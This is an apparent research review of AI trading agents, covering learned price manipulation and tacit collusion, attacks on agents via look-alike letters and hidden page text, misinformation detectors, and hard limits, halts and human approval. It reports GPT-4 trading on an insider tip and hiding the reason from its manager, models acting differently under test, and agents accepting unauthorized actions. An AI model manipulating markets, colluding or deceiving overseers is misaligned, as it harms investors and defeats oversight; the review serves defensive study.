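A purchase raises the price and a sale lowers it. With *δ* at 0.1, as in their experiment, 20 separate purchases of one unit each raise the price by 20*θ*. A single sale of all 20 units lowers it by only about 1.35*θ*, because 20^0.1 is about 1.35. A trader could therefore push the price up by buying one unit at a time, then sell everything in a single order. Larger orders also get worse prices, which limits the trader's profit.

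The learning program did not have this formula. After 500 practice rounds, it bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step. In moderately volatile markets, this strategy made money and did better than a method that used the right formula but had to estimate its parameters from limited data.

The program succeeded when volatility was moderate. When the researchers used a level taken from Microsoft's share price, which was more than five times as high, the profits could not be distinguished from random variation. Even a strategy calculated with perfect knowledge of the market made no statistically significant profit at that level in 1,000 tests. The reward formula also counts a purchase as income instead of a cost, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the program learned to sell first. Its early buying may therefore partly reflect how they wrote the reward.

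In an earlier simulation, Byrd found that a profit-seeking program could discover spoofing, which means placing orders and canceling them to give a false impression of supply or demand. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes another simulation, by Shearer and co-authors, in which a program trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders relied on. Together, these experiments make it credible that a profit objective can lead to manipulation, though some of the results are fragile.

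### Speculators that plan ahead

Several programs could manipulate a price together, which might be more damaging. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes research with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on a market with a few well-informed speculators. The market also has investors who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but can trade only a limited amount.

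*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that the manipulation starts with real news. To use invented prices, suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $105. The speculators all buy more than the news justifies, and the price reaches $108. Other investors see the rise and buy too, taking the price to $112. The speculators gradually sell to them, and the price returns to $105. The speculators have made a profit overall, and the investors who bought near the top have lost money. The same strategy can work in reverse after bad news.

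The programs that produced this pattern had a planning component, which estimates how current trades will change the situation later. Such a program can accept a poor price now because it predicts that it can sell at a better one later. The simpler Q-learning programs, which reacted to past outcomes, did not produce the pattern.

Two things make this hard to coordinate. Once the price is far above the true value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. And if one speculator breaks the pattern early, so that no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems by learning price triggers, which are rules that changed how they traded when the price crossed certain levels. They did so without exchanging messages.

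The destabilizing strategy emerged when many investors were chasing price movements. An earlier abstract by the same researchers, in the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), also describes a better outcome where AI traders coordinate to correct a wrong price. The AI traders can calm or destabilize the market, depending on its conditions.

Language-model agents could become victims of such manipulation, since *Dissecting AI Trading* found that they switched to chasing rising prices during bubbles. False posts could also help start the rise. In TicinoNews' *«L'IA potrebbe manipolare (anche) i mercati finanziari»* (2026), Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, imagines several agents buying the same share while social media posts spread optimism, then selling to ordinary investors, perhaps hundreds of times a day. The speculators studied by Dou and co-authors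 influence others only through their trades, and nobody has yet tested such trading in combination with false posts.

### Coordination without an agreement

In an explicit agreement, traders discuss and settle on a plan, such as buying together on Monday and selling on Wednesday. In tacit coordination, each trader learns how the others behave from prices and profits, and adjusts to them. The traders exchange no messages or promises, so investigators have no conversation to find. Whether manipulation law requires human intent is a separate question.

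Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a simpler form of coordination. Their speculators were learning programs with private information about an asset. If they competed fully, each would trade heavily on that information, and their combined orders would quickly move the price and reduce everyone's profit. The programs often traded less heavily and earned more than they would have by competing fully.

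According to Goldstein, the programs got there in different ways depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they used price triggers. If one program traded so heavily that the price crossed a threshold, the others began trading heavily too, and all of them earned less. Each program learned that it earned more by holding back. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs stopped using aggressive strategies after some bad results. This came from a shared flaw in how they learned, not from a threat of punishment. Neither pattern appeared at levels in between.

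In both cases, it became harder for other investors to trade without moving the price, and prices contained less information. An observer could not tell from high profits alone which mechanism was at work. Both mechanisms also differ from many agents selling after the same false headline, which does not require the agents to learn about one another.

These results come from Q-learning programs, and it is unclear how far they apply to language models. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, cites an experiment where Q-learning programs coordinated better than language models, whose behavior was more varied and harder to predict. But Ren and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 agents setting product prices soon charged more than the competitive price, without being told to collude. In another study, sellers in a simulated auction colluded much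 more when they could message each other.

An agent can give an honest reason for each decision and still contribute to a collusive outcome, so reading its explanations may not reveal the problem. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which the model whose explanations best matched its actual reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

### Would it work in a real market?

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are more realistic than laboratory experiments on people, because an algorithm does not know whether it is in a laboratory. This argument is good when applied to a simple Q-learning program but weaker for advanced language models, which Brunnermeier notes have sometimes changed their behavior when they detected signs of a test. The argument also does not show that the simulated market resembles a real one.

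A real manipulator would face rivals who can sell early and followers who can learn from their losses. Trading costs would reduce the profit, and surveillance could expose the manipulator. Fortune (2025) reported that the SEC was developing AI tools to detect unusual trading. Surveillance can help even when it misses the manipulator. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing strategies that adapted to evade detectors became less effective at moving the market.

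These obstacles are smaller in some markets. Brunnermeier points out that pushing up the price of a thinly traded asset is cheap, and that if many programs each trade a little, none may stand out as the manipulator. Learned manipulation therefore seems most plausible in obscure assets with many trend-following investors.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) studied cryptocurrency tokens linked to AI investment agents and found that their prices fell by 93% on average, with early buyers profiting at the expense of later ones. This resembles a pump and dump, in which promoters drive up a price and then sell. But the paper attributes the earlier rise in prices to excitement about AI, not to agents that had learned to manipulate buyers.

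The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. As with herding, Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. Trading systems may also have had few opportunities to mislead other traders so far. Brunnermeier told interviewers in 2026 that investment funds mostly used AI for analysis and that people generally still made the trading decisions.

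A firm could look for the behavior before giving a system access to social media. It could run the system in a simulated market with readers who react to posts, once with the system's own posts and once with neutral replacements:

gain from posting = profit with its own posts − profit with neutral posts

A trading system that profits from its own posts is not necessarily manipulating the market, since a true and useful post can also move a price. Regularly praising a stock just before selling it would be more suspicious, especially if the praise was false or contradicted the system's own forecast.

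Researchers could test for tacit coordination by forcing one program to trade more aggressively at random times. If the other programs then traded more aggressively too, and stopped when it returned to normal, that would suggest a price trigger. If they did not respond, their similar behavior would more likely come from shared data or a learning flaw. In a live market, firms would also have to record with their orders which version of an algorithm was running and what its operator had posted at the time.

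## Can manipulated text be detected before a trade is made?

Software can catch some manipulated text before a trade. Hidden edits leave traces that ordinary code can find, and a false figure may contradict market data the firm already has. A well-written report of an invented event is much harder to catch, because it can be worded just like real news. A trading system needs evidence from outside the text to recognize such a report, and that evidence takes time to collect.

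### Cleaning the text

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small filter that finds Cyrillic letters substituted for similar-looking Latin ones and changes them back before the headline reaches the model. It stopped their look-alike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. This perfect score was expected because the filter reverses the same list of substitutions that the attack used, and an attacker could choose characters that aren't on the list.

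A longer list would help only partly, because some look-alikes have legitimate uses. A vertical bar can pass for a lowercase L, but the researchers also found one used as a divider in a genuine Refinitiv headline, so a filter that converted every bar would corrupt some real headlines. A firm could instead flag any company name that mixes alphabets. But if the system then discards the headline, the attacker still succeeds, because the letter swap was meant to make the system miss the news.

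Filters for hidden text have similar gaps. Some tools remove text that a page marks as not displayed but miss text that is invisible because it is tiny or almost the same color as the background. Other tools take a picture of the page and read only what a person would see, but Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found this unreliable too.

Many developers may not clean the text at all. Rizvani and colleagues don't blame scraping tools for keeping hidden text, because these tools are supposed to copy a page as it is. But they concluded that Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, which people use to build and test trading strategies, did not clean scraped text enough to stop these attacks. They warned the maintainers in September 2025. They tested versions from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

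### Comparing a claim with market data

A false number can be easy to catch if the firm has the true one. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, give the example of a headline saying that Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% since its last earnings report. The false version says 0.6%. Nothing in the wording gives the change away, but a program with Hilton's share prices could apply a simple rule:

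flag the item if |claimed change − actual change| > tolerance

The gap here is 10.6 percentage points. The tolerance allows for small differences, such as when an article uses a midday price instead of the closing price. The same kind of check could have caught the old United Airlines story that resurfaced in 2008, because it gave an outdated share price.

Ordinary code is better suited than a language model to detecting manipulated text before a trade, since even GPT-5 often acted on false technical indicators that contradicted the real ones.

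A program that checks a report's figures against market prices should use prices from before the report appeared, so that a price move caused by a false story doesn't seem to confirm it. This check can't test claims without a figure, such as a report that a chief executive has been arrested.

### Can a classifier recognize false financial news?

Misinformation classifiers use a text's content to predict whether it is true. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 1,826 pairs of paragraphs based on financial news. Each pair contained an original and a version that GPT-4.1 had altered by changing a number, reversing a direction, exaggerating the tone or substituting a different cause. Financial experts checked the edits.

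When the models were given one paragraph without the one it was paired with, the best was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. A few labeled examples raised the best score only to 58.4%. The models often rejected genuine forecasts because they couldn't verify them, and accepted false reports written in the style of a news agency.

Most of the models did far better when they saw the original and the altered version side by side, and the best reached almost 98%. But this was a different task, because the models had to name the type of change. A trading firm that receives two conflicting versions of a story has to decide which one to believe.

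Training on the benchmark seems to solve the problem. Hoang and Nguyen won a competition based on it using Qwen2.5 models, with 96.3% accuracy on the private test set. The models had scored between 49% and 56% before training. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, reached 96% after training in Hoang and Nguyen's own tests.

A small model can't tell from a headline how far Hilton's shares rose, so it probably relied on some other clue. The errors clustered on stories where neither version had appeared in the training data. A model that has seen one version of a story may be able to recognize the other as its counterpart, but this doesn't help with new stories. The altered paragraphs may also share traces of GPT-4.1's style. Hoang and Nguyen don't think the errors point to memorization, arguing instead that a changed number leaves no linguistic trace. A better test would keep both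 versions of each test story out of the training data and use a different model to write the false ones.

*MFMDQwen* (2026) introduces a model that detects financial misinformation in several languages. The model ranked first on six of nine datasets, but its rank doesn't show how often it is wrong.

### Why the text alone is not enough

Wang and Saxena argue that better models can't fully solve this problem. Suppose one post truthfully reports that a company's chief executive has been arrested, and another falsely reports the same thing about a different company, in words that are identical apart from the names. A filter that uses only the text has no basis for flagging one and passing the other, because the text doesn't show whether the arrest happened.

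A standard result in statistics turns this into a limit on any such filter:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ *D*

*D* measures how much the wording of false items differs from that of genuine ones. It is 0 if both groups contain the same mix of texts and 1 if no text could appear in both. If *D* is 0.1, a filter that wrongly flags 5% of genuine news can catch at most 15% of false items.

An attacker wants *D* to be small. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, the false report of an arrest worked only when it had a named source and urgent wording, which real breaking news also has. A filter that blocked text with those features would also block real news.

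The limit applies only to filters that judge one item by its text before anyone has verified it. A filter that also uses market data, other news sources or proof of origin can do better. A text filter can also work well when the false items are clumsy or the manipulators have to reveal themselves.

Two studies of cryptocurrency promotion on Telegram, a messaging service, differed in how well text revealed manipulation. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (Moura, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) found that messages around suspected pump-and-dumps were linguistically indistinguishable from ordinary discussion. In *PumpSense* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), the best model caught 78% of the announcements that start a pump, and 89% of its alarms were correct.

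The two studies probably differ because they used different sources. Mahrous and Di Pietro studied 39 groups known for organizing pumps, where the organizer eventually has to tell members what to buy. Moura and colleagues studied 14,499 public channels on all kinds of subjects, where promoters can blend in. False news aimed at a trading system is more like the messages in the public channels.

### Why most alarms can be false

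Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because almost all news is genuine. As an illustration, suppose that one in every 1,000 items is false, and that a detector catches 90% of false items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. In a feed of 100,000 items:

correct alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

share of alarms that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

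Someone checking these alarms would have to read about 56 genuine items for every false one. This problem does not appear in the competition that Hoang and Nguyen won, because half of its items are false.

In this example, half of the alarms would be correct if the false positive rate were about 0.09%. Mahrous and Di Pietro's results imply a slightly lower rate, but pump announcements are unusually distinctive. The language models that Zhang and Stadie tested wrongly flagged 46% of genuine articles.

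A larger share of alarms will be correct if a firm checks only the items that are about to cause a large trade. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 items would do so, and 50 of those 1,000 are false. The same detector would then raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so roughly half would be correct. The share rises because false items are more common among those checked, even though the detector is no more accurate than before.

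### Evidence from outside the text

A company could sign its announcements digitally. Its software would use a secret key to create a code that matches the exact text, and anyone could check that code with a public key. The check would fail if someone changed even one letter, including to one that looks identical. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims the company itself has attested, for example with a filing number from EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system.

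A signature proves where a text came from but not that it is true, so it would not stop a dishonest company from publishing false statements. A missing signature could have exposed the Emulex hoax if investors had expected the company to sign its press releases. Signatures would not have helped with a false report of explosions at the White House, because no listed company would be responsible for announcing them. Genuine scoops usually lack a company's signature too, so a system that required one would miss them.

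Provenance records require less cooperation from companies. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors record each headline's source and retrieval time, and keep both the original code and a copy of what a reader would have seen. They also want vendors to disclose how they clean text. These records would mainly help a firm trace a bad headline afterwards, but some could prevent a trade, as a reliable publication date might have prevented trades on the old United story.

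Corroboration means checking whether sources that don't depend on one another report the same thing. Suppose each of two outlets gets a certain kind of claim wrong 1% of the time:

chance that both are wrong = chance that the first is wrong × chance that the second is wrong when the first is

Suppose two outlets each have a 1% chance of publishing a false report. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If the second always copies the first, the chance stays at 1%, so the second report adds no evidence. The false tariff headline of 2025 appeared in more than one place, but nobody could trace its source.

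There is little direct evidence on how well corroboration would protect a trading agent. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), which covers misinformation in general, reports that using external sources improved detection by 6.0% for one model and 20.6% for another. Wang and Saxena expect independent news feeds to protect an agent better than an aggregator whose analysts all read the same feed, but they haven't tested this. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed both verified a news item's source and compared the item with coverage from other outlets.

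### Accounts that work together

On social media, one person can use many accounts to create the appearance of agreement. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, studied about 9 million tweets about stocks from May to September 2017. They found groups of accounts promoting obscure, low-value stocks by mentioning them alongside popular, valuable ones. The companies' industries did not explain why the stocks were mentioned together.

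A bot-detection program classified 71% of the accounts that posted the suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% of them within a few months. The suspensions give some support to the program's classifications, though Twitter may have missed some bots and suspended other accounts for unrelated reasons. The 71% figure covers only accounts already under suspicion, not everyone who tweeted about stocks.

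Checking accounts one at a time works poorly because newer bots imitate people well. Cresci and colleagues cite a test in which even tech-savvy people couldn't identify these bots accurately. A program that compares many accounts can look for signs of coordination, such as hundreds of accounts promoting the same stocks in the same minutes. A trading system could then count the group as a single source. Language models now make it easy to give every account its own wording, but the accounts still have to promote the same stock at about the same time.

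A burst of messages is not enough to show manipulation. Moura and colleagues searched more than 20 million Telegram messages from 2021 and 2022 and found 9,799 unusual bursts of discussion about particular cryptocurrencies. Only 302 coincided with a clear jump in the market, and 47 fit the pattern of a pump-and-dump. A system that treated every burst as manipulation would raise more than 200 alarms for each suspected pump-and-dump, though some of the other bursts may have been failed attempts.

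### What does it cost to wait?

Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage from fresh news fades within seconds to minutes. Denials often take longer to arrive. One came about four minutes after the Associated Press tweet and another 19 minutes after the United story, and by then prices had passed their lowest point.

Whether it pays to wait depends on how likely the item is to be false. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss from trading on a false item, *G* the gain from trading immediately on a true one, and *d* the share of that gain lost by waiting. If the check catches every false item, waiting pays on average when

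*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *G*

Suppose trading on a false item loses $5,000 (*L*), trading on a true one gains $1,000 (*G*), and waiting for confirmation loses 80% of that gain. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the probability that the item is false (*p*) is above about 14%. If one in 1,000 routine items is false, waiting to confirm them all would cost far more than it saved. But an unknown account's report that a chief executive has been arrested could easily be more than 14% likely to be false. A firm can therefore trade quickly on most news and wait for confirmation of surprising claims from weak sources.

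Slower systems have more time to check claims. One that trades only at the next morning's opening, like the system of Rizvani and colleagues, could do so overnight without delaying its trades. Even fast traders may have more time than they think. In the study of RavenPack's news scores, only about an eighth of the price movement over two minutes typically came in the first five seconds, though those data end in 2012.

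### Finding manipulation afterwards

Moura and colleagues could narrow thousands of bursts down to 47 because they knew what happened next, which a system deciding whether to buy does not. They compared each cryptocurrency with Bitcoin and with coins tied to the dollar to rule out market-wide movements, then checked whether most of the price jump had disappeared or trading had dried up.

Surveillance after the event can help find the person responsible, but it can't stop a bad trade. Regulators may also be able to see who bought shortly before a false post and sold soon after. The 47 events are only suspected cases, since a price can also jump and fall back when investors overreact to genuine news.

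Some surveillance could be fast enough to limit the damage. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that methods based on market data typically detect a pump tens of seconds after unusual trading begins, whereas their models look for the pump's announcement. The faster model assesses a group of messages in about 9 millionths of a second. But the group can include up to five messages sent after the announcement, and that time excludes the wait for them.

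Supervisors are turning to AI for this work. Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, said his agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on December 4 that agencies were using AI to monitor communications and firms' exposure to losses.

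Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence. People would still make the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*.

Trading firms also monitor their own staff and systems. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reported that AI could help them track abuse across different financial products and trading venues. This would be useful if, for example, someone spread a false story about a company's shares and profited by trading options. Little public data exists on how often such tools find real manipulation or flag innocent traders.

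### How to judge a detector

The share of false items a detector catches is a poor measure of protection, because some false items would never have changed a trade. Suppose 100 false items reach an agent and 62 of them would change its trade. Two detectors each catch 50 items and have the same false positive rate:

| | Harmless items caught | Harmful items caught | Remaining attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
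| Detector A | 38 | 12 | 50% |
| Detector B | 0 | 50 | 12% |

Both detectors catch half of the false items, but B offers far more protection. Remaining attack success can also mislead if reported alone, because a detector that blocks all news would reduce it to zero. Wang and Saxena therefore propose comparing detectors by their remaining attack success at the same false positive rate. They also recommend reporting results across a range of alarm thresholds, so that a firm can see how much genuine news it would lose for each improvement in safety.

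The test should include attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid it. Otherwise, a filter that only reverses a known list of letter substitutions would look perfect.

A test of a detector should also include genuine news as dramatic as the false items. Wang and Saxena's protocol measures false positives on ordinary news about each stock, so a detector that blocked every report of an arrest, resignation or takeover could still get a perfect score.

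## What limits the loss when detection fails, and how can a firm show it?

A firm can limit losses from a false report without knowing it is false. It can cap the trade's size, stop the system after a loss or a sharp price move, or ask a person to approve large orders. In a simulated market, a fast halt and hard limits kept trading agents from causing or deepening a crash, while the pause that US exchanges use never started after a false headline. There is much less evidence from live systems, and most published designs for trading agents lack these controls.

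### Capping a trade that rests on one report

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena propose limiting how much one unconfirmed item can change an agent's holdings. Ordinary code would score each item by whether it fits the market data and whether other sources agree, and a lower score would allow a smaller trade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a related scheme in which limits on order size, position and daily loss can vary with the level of assurance about the agent.

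Suppose a firm's rule is to trade at most 5% of capital on unconfirmed news. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, an agent that had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000 put about $16,000 into a stock after false good news. If capital means the agent's own money, the rule would limit that purchase to $500. The table uses an assumed price move of 10% once the truth comes out.

| | Without the cap | With the cap |
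|---|---:|---:|
| Purchase after the report | $16,000 | $500 |
| Loss if the report is false and the price falls 10% | $1,600 | $50 |
| Loss as a share of the agent's own money | 16% | 0.5% |
| Gain if the report is true and the price rises 10% | $1,600 | $50 |

The cap costs as much on a true report as it saves on a false one, so on these figures it raises average profit only if the report is more likely to be false than true. Its purpose is to limit the worst outcome, much like insurance. The cap costs less when confirmation comes quickly. If the agent can buy the rest of the position while half of the rise remains, it recovers nearly half of the missed gain.

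The rule should apply one limit to all unconfirmed reports about a company, because 32 separate purchases of $500 would add up to $16,000. The code also has to identify which trades depend on unconfirmed news. An agent's own explanation may be wrong, so a firm could run the agent with and without the unconfirmed items and cap the difference between the two orders, though this needs an extra model call.

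Sales are harder to cap because a cap protects the owner from a false report of an arrest but traps the owner in a falling stock if the report is true. A cap could still help the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents each own $30,000 of the same stock, and most sell everything after a false headline. If each agent could sell only 5% of its holding, or 15 shares, their combined sales would drop from about 467 shares per second to 23. By the rule of thumb for that market, the price would then fall by about $0.29 instead of $5.80. Nobody has tested such a cap, in a simulation or with real money.

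### Limits outside the model

A hard limit is a cap on position or loss that ordinary code enforces outside the model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena describe how Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in 2012 when no such limit stopped its software. Old code became active again on one server. Customers had placed only 212 orders, but in trying to fill them the system sent out over 4 million of its own within 45 minutes. The failure did not involve false text, but a cap on total orders would have limited the loss whatever the cause.

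*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. Its code caps each trade, the total amount at risk, and the amount at risk on any one event. The last of these is useful against false news, because one story can prompt several related trades. The code also closes any position that has lost too much, and it stops opening new ones when the account has fallen too far from its peak:

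drawdown = (highest account value − current value) ÷ highest account value

An account that rose to $12,000 and then fell to $10,200 has a drawdown of 15%.

Writing the same rules in the agent's prompt is less reliable than enforcing them in code. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose an order in a fixed format, and ordinary code decides whether to authorize it. Ren and colleagues report that in their test, an agent with direct access accepted all 36 unauthorized actions, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separated design accepted none and still allowed all eight valid orders. The test was small and checked only how well each design enforced the rules. A purchase based on false news usually breaks no rule, so the code would allow it unless it was too large.

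Options need a different kind of limit, because the size of an order can be a poor guide to its risk. A trader who sells one option often buys another to limit the possible loss. In an example from Wang and Saxena, such a pair can lose at most $400 per contract, but without the protective option the loss can reach $9,900. The code should therefore calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a review of code for options-trading agents, describes one system that always sends the whole combination as a single order, so the agent cannot leave out the protective option. Code there also screens every trade first, and the model can only decline it.

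When a position reaches its loss limit, the code can sell it or stop the agent from trading. Selling prevents further losses for a single firm, if it can find buyers at a reasonable price. But in the simulation, shared stop-losses collapsed the price even with a fast halt, because the sales bypassed the halt. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend stopping the agent. A stopped agent still owns its shares, however, so its loss can keep growing. A cap on position size avoids this problem because it applies before the trade.

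### Why the exchange pause never started

Wang and Saxena tested four controls on 400 simulated agents:

- The fast halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, defined as more than three standard deviations of price changes in a calm market. It needs no model call.
- The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
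- The second-source rule lets agents act on a headline only if another source confirms it.
- The exchange pause copies Limit Up-Limit Down, the US rule that briefly stops trading in a stock whose price moves too far too fast.

The table shows the average of the deepest falls in each run, for agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions.

| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares in 10 minutes | Sale of 220,000 shares in 5 minutes |
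|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the false headline, which covered three models and groups of 200 and 400 agents, or in 1,500 runs with replayed hoaxes. This is because the rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading only if the price stays 5% below that average for 15 seconds.

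Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The last five minutes then consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96:

five-minute average = (1 × $100 + 4 × $96) ÷ 5 = $96.80

lowest allowed price = 0.95 × $96.80 = $91.96

The price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit, because the limit has fallen with it. A sudden drop to $92 would have crossed the initial limit of $95, but the agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the price falls gradually. The 5% band also applies to large stocks, while the simulated stock is thinly traded. Real exchanges generally allow smaller stocks to move further, which would make a pause even less likely.

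The second-source rule was the best protection against the false headline but did nothing when agents were reacting to the price. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the fast halt and hard limits prevented all of those crashes. Hard limits alone still allowed a crash in 6% of headline runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

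Across 15 versions of the simulation with different markets and agents, the fast halt and hard limits kept the deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. But every agent had these controls, and one firm's halt would not stop other firms' agents from selling.

The halt also responded only to falling prices, so it would not have stopped agents from buying on false good news. And a halt begins only when the price moves enough. A small fund that buys Nvidia shares because of a false report barely affects the price, so it has to rely on a cap.

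### What the controls cost

Both controls can interrupt ordinary trading, because the agents' own orders sometimes move the price enough to trigger a halt. In a calm hour, the fast halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini average would block new orders for about 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive trigger, at five standard deviations, cut the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts and still gave good protection.

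With both controls on, the Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per hour instead of 9.8%. Much of that reduction came from the 300-share cap, which equaled their starting position, so they could not buy more. With a 600-share cap, they again traded 9.8% per hour, and the protection hardly changed.

Wang and Saxena also simulated true bad news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

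These results measure lost trading volume and losses compared with holding. They don't measure the profit a fast firm would give up when its controls keep it from selling on true news before everyone else, which is the cost most likely to make a firm loosen those controls.

### Approval by a person

A firm can also require a person to approve large or unusual orders. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed record of human approval. It describes an agent that has traded simulated money at live prices since August 2026. Every night the agent reviews the day's trading and proposes changes to its own trading rules.

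For two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each of these changes. The operator accepted four and rejected two, both of which had passed all the software checks. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically once they passed those checks, and all 56 did. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own, typically after about eight days.

The person therefore objected to things that fixed checks could not assess. Whether the person was right is less clear, because the objections were disagreements about the market and the study covers one operator. The study also didn't test approval against false news. Still, the eight-day delay shows a risk of reviewing decisions afterwards, since a rule based on a false report could have guided trades for more than a week.

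An approver who reads only the agent's summary may believe the same false headline. Zhang's approval screen shows the price when a rule triggered, the current price and whether the market is open. For an order based on news, it would also help to show the original report, its source and whether anyone has confirmed it. Wang and Saxena warn that someone who approves a hundred correct proposals a day is unlikely to spot a bad one, which is a good reason to reserve approval for a few orders.

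Zhang exempts trades that close an option position from value caps, because closing the position reduces risk. A firm could also exempt trades that reduce risk from approval, but then a false report could still make the agent sell everything.

### What published designs contain

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena also rated 15 academic designs for trading agents on nine measures, four of how a system copes with a market shock and five of security. No design earned full credit on any shock measure, and about two thirds of those ratings were the lowest possible. None of the papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the model.

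Seven of the designs have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. The researchers found stop-loss values only in a report field that the model fills in and in a strategy that the program never runs. The paper for QuantAgent, a design for fast trading, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

Seven releases were each rated on nine measures, once from the paper and once from the code. The two ratings agreed in 39 of the 63 cases, and the code scored better in 21 and worse in three. Ten of the 21 better scores arose because none of the releases can send an order to a broker, and that protection disappears once a user connects one. Agreement drops to 31 if partial evidence of a control counts as no evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated the code in three separate runs, which agreed on 56 of the 63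 ratings. It had already seen the ratings from the papers, which may have influenced its own.

Xia and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey. Papers often mention position limits and kill switches, which stop all trading at once, but rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

These are academic designs, not production systems, and a bank or hedge fund may have strict limits in its order software even if its model has none. Brokers can also apply their own limits. Wang and Saxena argue that production systems are unlikely to have solved these problems without deliberate security work, but they could not inspect any. They cite a 2026 survey of 230 banking professionals that found 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The survey covered AI in banking generally, so it is weak evidence about trading. The audit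 is more relevant to individual developers, who can copy the released code and connect it to a brokerage account.

### Records that explain a trade

After a bad trade, a firm needs to find out what caused it, and the agent's explanation may not help. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

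They propose a simple test, which is whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from the records alone. The reviewer would need:

- the inputs, with their sources and arrival times
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the intent and authorization behind the order
- the model version and settings
- any human approval or change

None of the studies they surveyed recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

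Ren and colleagues' invented case of the altered Nvidia headline shows how such records would help. The news log shows when the headline arrived, and a check with the original source confirms that it never published the headline. The memory log connects the headline to both of the agent's purchases. The agent's count is 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement lists 2,800, because the broker filled only 800 of the last 1,000. The firm can then remove the false information and correct the position without undoing an unrelated bond trade.

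Minor errors in records can also mislead people. A screen in Zhang's system showed the time the agent submitted an order as its execution time, which caused a 17-hour misunderstanding.

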